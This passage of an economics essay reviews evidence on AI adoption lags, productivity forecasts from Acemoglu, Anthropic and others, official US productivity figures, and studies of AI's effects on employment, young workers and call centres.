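AI researchers also expect a long lag between AI being able to do all work and AI actually doing it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, cites a large 2023 survey of their forecasts. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires firms to deploy them. Rewording a question can move these forecasts by ten to fifteen years, and the lag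 shrank from about 104 years in the 2022 survey to 69 in the 2023 one.

The weakness of the normal-technology view is that it is too broad. Where mistakes do little harm and are easy to spot, as in much programming, people were using AI heavily within about three years of ChatGPT's release. Its prediction that AI will take decades to spread looks plausible for hospitals but much less so for software.

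The best evidence for fast diffusion is that ChatGPT use began growing faster among both early and late adopters in early 2026, which better models may have caused. The rapid growth of agents' work at Anthropic also suggests fast diffusion. But those agents spent most of their session time waiting for a person, and the amount of software developers release has grown much less than the amount of code they produce. Agents have reduced the work of setup more than the work of checking. They also can't change a law or accept liability.

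Payroll data so far are evidence against a sudden transformation. Esposito and Zhang simulated a 50% gain in AI's efficiency. Paid hours fell by 4.6% when the gain reached every firm at once, but dipped by about 0.2% and then recovered when it spread over seven years. Employment up to early 2026 shows no fall like the one in the sudden case. These data can't distinguish a slow spread of AI from no effect on jobs, because a 0.2% dip would be too small to see.

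OpenAI measures the overhang by how much reasoning its models do for each user. Among subscribers to the same ChatGPT plan, a user at the 95th percentile uses seven times as much reasoning as the median user, and OpenAI staff average 15 times as much as the typical subscriber. These ratios are weak evidence that capability is going unused. The heaviest users of almost any product use it far more than the typical user, and harder questions take more reasoning, so the gap may only reflect differences in people's work. OpenAI calls the measure an imperfect proxy.

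Its figures on unused features are stronger evidence. Among active users of the corporate version, 19% had never tried data analysis and 14% had never tried the reasoning models, although their employers were paying for them. Use was far higher in Danish workplaces where employers supplied tools, encouragement and training, which also supports OpenAI's view.

Skill and access do not guarantee more output, though. A survey of Korean workers, reported in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), found that users of generative AI saved 3.8% of their time but mostly worked less intensely instead of producing more. Danish users, by contrast, said they moved on to other tasks. If the Korean pattern is common, closing the overhang would make work easier but do little for firms' results. Incentives, which are half of what OpenAI calls "agency", may then matter more than the training that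 OpenAI emphasises in its programmes for governments.

Those programmes are also a reason for suspicion, because OpenAI sells AI to firms and governments and gains if they conclude that low use is their own problem and that more access will solve it. Evans, quoted in Willison (2026), calls the gap "a way to avoid saying that you don't have clear product-market fit". His evidence is that most people use ChatGPT a couple of times a week at most and can't think of a use for it on an ordinary day.

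Survey data partly support his view. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) reports that nearly 90% of generative AI users use it every week, but only a quarter use it daily. One of the three surveys it tracks shows use at work falling, and executives in most of the countries surveyed expect their firms to use generative AI less over the next three years.

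Evans's explanation fits the evidence less well inside companies that pay for AI. Firms that had already adopted ChatGPT went on to use far more of it, which customers of a weak product rarely do. His explanation is also hard to reconcile with the fact that some workers use AI for most of their tasks while others with the same tasks hardly use it. A weak product should disappoint both groups, unless the heavy users overestimate how much it helps them, as the developers in METR's 2025 study did. A trial that trained randomly chosen staff and measured their finished work, instead of their AI use or their own estimates, would distinguish Evans's view from OpenAI's.

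## What the gap means for productivity and jobs so far

Economists' forecasts of AI's effect on productivity differ by more than a factor of ten. Much of the difference comes from how much work they expect AI to affect and how much they expect it to save there. The best-known low forecast is by Daron Acemoglu, one of the economists who developed the task view of jobs. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, multiplies three numbers:

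0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066

Tasks exposed to AI make up 19.9% of the economy, 23% of those are worth automating within ten years, and AI cuts their cost by 14.4% on average. Total factor productivity is then about 0.66% higher after ten years than it would be without AI, or less than 0.07 percentage points of extra growth a year.

The 19.9% comes from Eloundou and colleagues' exposure ratings. The 23% comes from Svanberg and colleagues' estimate for computer vision, which Acemoglu applied to AI in general. The 14.4% comes from early experiments on how much labour AI saves, scaled down because labour is only part of a task's cost.

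### Why three numbers are enough

The calculation relies on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. For small cost savings,

rise in total factor productivity ≈ sum over tasks of (task's share of the economy × fall in its cost)

If invoicing makes up 2% of the economy and becomes 10% cheaper, productivity rises by 0.2%. Firms may also shift staff and money between tasks in response, but in an efficient economy this adds almost nothing, because they already spend each dollar where it does the most good.

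The theorem is less accurate when savings are large. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from Anthropic, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) give an example in which the formula gives a gain of 3.2% and the exact solution of their model gives 2.9%. Their model assumes that tasks depend on one another, so the work that AI doesn't speed up holds back the rest. The formula also doesn't specify how long the gain takes. The ten years are Acemoglu's assumption about how long adoption takes.

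If 50% of exposed tasks were worth automating instead of 23%, the gain would be 0.199 × 0.50 × 0.144, or about 1.4%. Even if firms automated every exposed task, it would be only 2.9%. For a much larger gain, AI would have to affect more than a fifth of the economy, save far more than 14.4%, or have effects the formula leaves out.

Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses the same framework with different inputs. It counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities, and it projects that generative AI will raise productivity and GDP by about 1.5% by 2035.

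### Better models, new tasks and faster science

Acemoglu's three inputs describe the AI of about 2023. Better models could raise all of them by doing more tasks, needing less checking and saving more time on each task. If 30% of the economy were exposed, half of that were worth automating and the saving were 30%, the gain would be 4.5%. None of those figures is extreme, but the result is almost seven times Acemoglu's forecast. This objection is about the inputs, so both sides can use the same formula.

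The formula leaves out new tasks because it counts only savings on work that people already do. If a shop that never paid for a lawyer starts using AI to review its contracts, the shop is better off, but none of its existing costs have fallen. Earlier technologies created a lot of new work. Korinek and colleagues cite research by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which found that new tasks for workers kept pace with automation between 1947 and 1987 but were created at about half the rate of automation from 1987 to 2017. In Korinek and colleagues' model, new tasks return some income to workers but add no separate gain in output, so the model may also understate the benefit.

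AI could also speed up research, which would raise productivity across the economy. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole economic effect but leaves out its most important channels.

That omission may not matter much for the next few years. Korinek and colleagues include research in their model and find that AI raises the stock of useful ideas by only 0.07% to 0.61% by 2030. In their model, the share of GDP spent on research rises slowly and is the same with or without AI. So if AI makes the economy 5% larger, the research budget is also 5% larger, and annual productivity growth rises from 1.00% to at most 1.05%. Such small additions take decades to build up. But the model leaves out some ways research and automation could speed each other up, and Korinek and colleagues call their result a likely lower bound. It is weak evidence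 against the view that AI systems will do most research themselves.

### A higher estimate from Claude's records

In January 2026 Anthropic estimated that widespread use of AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth for a decade. Anthropic used Claude to estimate, from records of Claude conversations, how long each task would take a person working alone and how long it took with AI, then combined the time savings across tasks and occupations.

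The company's adjustments lower the figure considerably. It first multiplied each task's time saving by Claude's success rate on that task. It then assumed that tasks within a job are hard to substitute for one another, so the ones AI doesn't speed up become bottlenecks.

| Extra productivity growth per year, in percentage points | Claude.ai records | API records |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 1.8 | 1.8 |
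| Allowing for failed tasks | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Allowing for bottleneck tasks | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Allowing for both | 0.8 | 0.6 |

If workers could instead shift their time towards the tasks that AI speeds up most, the unadjusted figure would rise to between 2.2 and 2.6 points.

Even the lowest of these figures adds up to about 6% over ten years, roughly nine times Acemoglu's 0.66%. The two aren't strictly comparable, because labour productivity also rises when workers get more equipment, but most of the difference comes from the size of the savings. Claude's estimates imply that AI makes tasks needing a high-school education about nine times faster and tasks needing a college degree about twelve times faster, while Acemoglu assumes a cost saving of 14.4%.

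Claude's estimates are probably too high for the wider economy, because people presumably bring Claude the tasks where it helps. The adjustment for failure also treats a failed task as saving no time, though the user has usually lost time writing instructions and reading the result. On the other hand, the records are from November 2025, and models have become more reliable since then.

### Scenarios that separate capability from use

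Anthropic's economists chose far smaller savings when they built their scenarios for 2030. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI currently makes a person 35% to 57% more productive on a task, based on field trials and experience at leading firms. Estimates from Claude conversations imply a roughly fivefold gain. In the scenarios,

rise in total factor productivity ≈ labour's share of income × share of tasks AI affects × share of occasions on which people use it × gain on each occasion

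In the formula, the first factor is labour's share, 0.6, the second is capability, and the third is the extent of use. Anton Korinek, who leads Anthropic's research on the economics of transformative AI, told Michigan Public (*A new Anthropic model*, 2026) that AI that can do amazing things will have no economic impact if nobody uses it. The third factor would then be zero, and so would the gain.

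| Assumptions and results for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of occasions on which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Total factor productivity compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
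| Employment in office and professional work since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment rate, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

If AI became as capable as in the extreme scenario but people used it no more than in the modest one, it would do 10% of all work (0.50 × 0.20), less than in the substantial scenario. If each use brought the same gain as in the modest scenario, total factor productivity would rise by about 1.8%.

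GDP rises by more than productivity because firms also invest in more computers and other capital. Whether people hand tasks to AI or work on them with it makes little difference to productivity. It mainly affects how income is divided between labour and capital. In the extreme scenario, where AI completes 90% of its work alone, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and say that today's data can't rule out any of them. The scenarios all start from the same readings for mid-2026, and almost all the differences between them appear after 2027. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lets readers put their own assumptions into the model.

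AI's effect may still be small. Under the starting values, AI affects 14% of tasks and people use it for those tasks 10% of the time, so it does 1.4% of all work. With the assumed gains, it has raised total factor productivity by between 0.25% and 0.38% so far.

These values may be too low. The 14% is the average observed exposure across occupations, so it already leaves out tasks for which few people use Claude. Multiplying it by a measure of use partly counts low use twice. For 2030, Korinek and colleagues chose shares of 20% to 50% to span the ratings of what is feasible, so some of the apparent growth in capability comes from switching from a measure of use to a measure of feasibility. The model's starting point is also lower than worker surveys suggest. In the surveys, AI assists 6.3% of work hours and saves 2.2%, while the model starts with a saving of roughly 0.4% to 0.6%. Workers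 may overestimate their savings, as developers in METR's study did, or keep some of the saved time for themselves.

### The official productivity figures

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), US productivity (output per hour outside farming) rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. It was 2.4% higher than a year earlier. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.3% a year, up from 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019.

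A single quarter's figures are a poor guide to AI's effect on productivity. A month earlier, Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reported the Bureau's first estimate for the same quarter. The revision added 1.3 points to the annualised rate and raised the annual increase from 2.1% to 2.4%. The second change alone is about as large as the whole effect of AI implied by Korinek and colleagues' starting values.

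Few economists have tried to estimate how much of this growth is due to AI. Reuters' *US third-quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* (2026) linked a jump in productivity in 2025 to heavy business investment in AI. But this investment can raise labour productivity even if the average office hardly uses AI, because data centres and chips give the economy more capital per hour of work.

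Productivity is about 5% higher than it would have been if it had kept growing by 1.5% a year after 2019. In a rough calculation, Korinek and colleagues' starting values explain only a small part of that difference, even after allowing for the capital that automation adds. AI could explain a little over 2 of the 5 points if every hour that workers say they saved had gone into extra output. Some of the faster growth came before ChatGPT, and 89% of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' surveys reported no effect on productivity. AI has probably contributed something, but it is unlikely to be the main cause.

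Labour's share of output in the same sector fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The share also falls in the scenarios with a lot of automation, but it had been falling for decades before generative AI, so the new low is little evidence of AI's effect.

### Jobs: young workers and everyone else

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) is the largest current study of AI and US employment. It uses ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month up to June 2026, and sorts occupations by GPT-4's 2023 exposure ratings and, separately, by how people use Claude for their tasks. The study found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% after November 2022, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

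Workers aged 22 to 25 are the exception. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the most exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest (1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10). By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

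Employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and they have not adjusted base pay. The fall in young people's employment is concentrated in occupations where people use Claude mainly to automate tasks. Employment is flat or rising where people mainly use it to support their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these facts descriptive and don't claim that AI caused them. More and less exposed occupations had diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they control for how much education an occupation needs, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Their sample includes only firms that were in the data throughout the period, and over-represents large firms.

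Some economists blame the steep rise in interest rates in 2022 and 2023 rather than AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after rates peaked, and that it remains when they account for each occupation's sensitivity to rates. It is also not obvious why higher rates would hurt young workers most in the occupations where AI automates tasks. Education is harder to rule out as an explanation, because AI may be best at the written knowledge that graduates bring to a first job. If so, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect.

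Government records show a similar pattern. *You're (not) Hired*, a study published by the Census Bureau, compares industries in each state by their exposure to AI. In the most exposed fifth, the number of early-career workers fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. But hiring seems to have fallen almost immediately. In September 2023, ten months after the release, only 3.7% of firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. Firms may have cut hiring because they expected AI to do the work, but since the fall came before most of them used AI, it could also have another cause.

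In a study for Anthropic, Massenkoff and McCrory used a monthly government survey of households to compare the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure with the 30% who have none. They found no clear difference in how unemployment changed after ChatGPT's release. Among people aged 22 to 25, however, the rate of starting jobs in the most exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022. That fall is only just statistically significant, and it did not occur among older workers.

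Their unemployment test could detect a difference of about one percentage point or more. In the modest scenario for 2030, unemployment among office and professional workers doesn't rise, and in the substantial one it rises by 1.6 points over three and a half years. Flat unemployment in early 2026 therefore rules out a sudden collapse in office work but is compatible with both scenarios.

Yale's Budget Lab tracked how the mix of occupations changes over time. According to Anthropic's summary of the lab's October 2025 results, the changes so far were unremarkable. This method doesn't depend on an exposure score, but it can miss a fall in the hiring of beginners if an occupation stays the same size.

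Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study, which relied on workers' own reports of AI use, found no effect on pay. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues likewise put the economic effects in Denmark at under 1% and contrast them with a 13% fall in junior hiring at US companies that adopted AI. Denmark's labour market differs from the US one, and the Danish survey took place in late 2024, before most of the recent improvement in models.

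### Why the studies give different answers

Part of the disagreement comes from how studies measure AI. Suppose firms would normally employ 1,000 translators, 400 of whom use AI. Because AI saves time, the firms hire 50 fewer beginners. The other 950 translators earn the same whether or not they use AI.

A survey that compares AI users with non-users finds no effect, because the 50 people who were never hired aren't in it. A study based on exposure compares translators with a less exposed occupation and finds a 5% fall in employment. A study based on one AI company's records finds the same fall if translators use that company's product. If most of them use a rival's product, the study counts translation as a low-use occupation, and the fall makes AI use appear to help employment. An unemployment survey may find nothing, since the 50 people may be studying or working in shops.

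| Measure of AI | What the study compares | What it can miss or confuse |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure ratings | Occupations that AI could affect more or less | Whether anyone uses AI, and other changes that affect office work |
| Usage records | Occupations with more or less recorded use | Users of rival products, and differences in who the customers are |
| Workers' own reports | People who use AI and similar people who don't | People whom firms never hired, and effects that reach users and non-users alike |
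| No measure | The mix of occupations over time | Changes within an occupation, and the cause of any change |

The choice of measure within each type also matters. When Yin and Ogut reweighted observed exposure to match the US workforce, the estimated fall in employment shrank by 93%. By contrast, Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025), of the Economic Innovation Group, a US research organisation, got similar findings with each of five exposure measures from four papers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found the gap among young workers when they used several alternative measures. Agreement between exposure scores is limited reassurance, though, because most of them rank office work above manual work and so share the same weakness.

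The studies disagree less than their headlines suggest. Most find little change in total employment, and those that look at young workers in US occupations exposed to AI find weaker hiring. Young people's job prospects have also worsened, and SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, puts unemployment among new graduates at 5.6% in early 2026. But none of these studies has separated AI's share of this worsening from other causes.

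### Call centres

One would expect job losses to appear first in customer service, because its representatives have the second-highest observed exposure of any occupation. In *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026), the workforce data firm Revelio Labs reports that employment in the world's call centres is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The fall began in rich countries at about the time AI chatbots spread.

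That is a fall of less than 2% a year. Call centres lose many staff every year, so firms could shrink at this pace largely by not replacing people who leave. The fall would be much larger if it depended on exposure alone, but the level of AI use and customer demand both limit the effect. About 30% of US representatives use AI in their work. If it makes each of them 15% to 30% more productive, the range in field experiments, and about half of that gain goes into doing more of the same work, as Korinek and colleagues assume, employment would fall by about 2% to 5%. This calculation applies an American rate of use to a global workforce and ignores the bots that answer customers directly, so its closeness to 5.3% may be luck.

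The Philippines, where many foreign companies run their call centres, doesn't show the same decline. Its industry association says that contact centre and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026). Both reports can be right, because companies in rich countries may be cutting expensive staff at home while moving the remaining work to cheaper places. Business process firms also do accounting and other office work that a count of call centres leaves out. However, the association has an interest in reporting growth.

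In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the workers who leave call centres find other customer service, sales or office work, but usually for less pay. That loss of pay would not show up in a study of unemployment.
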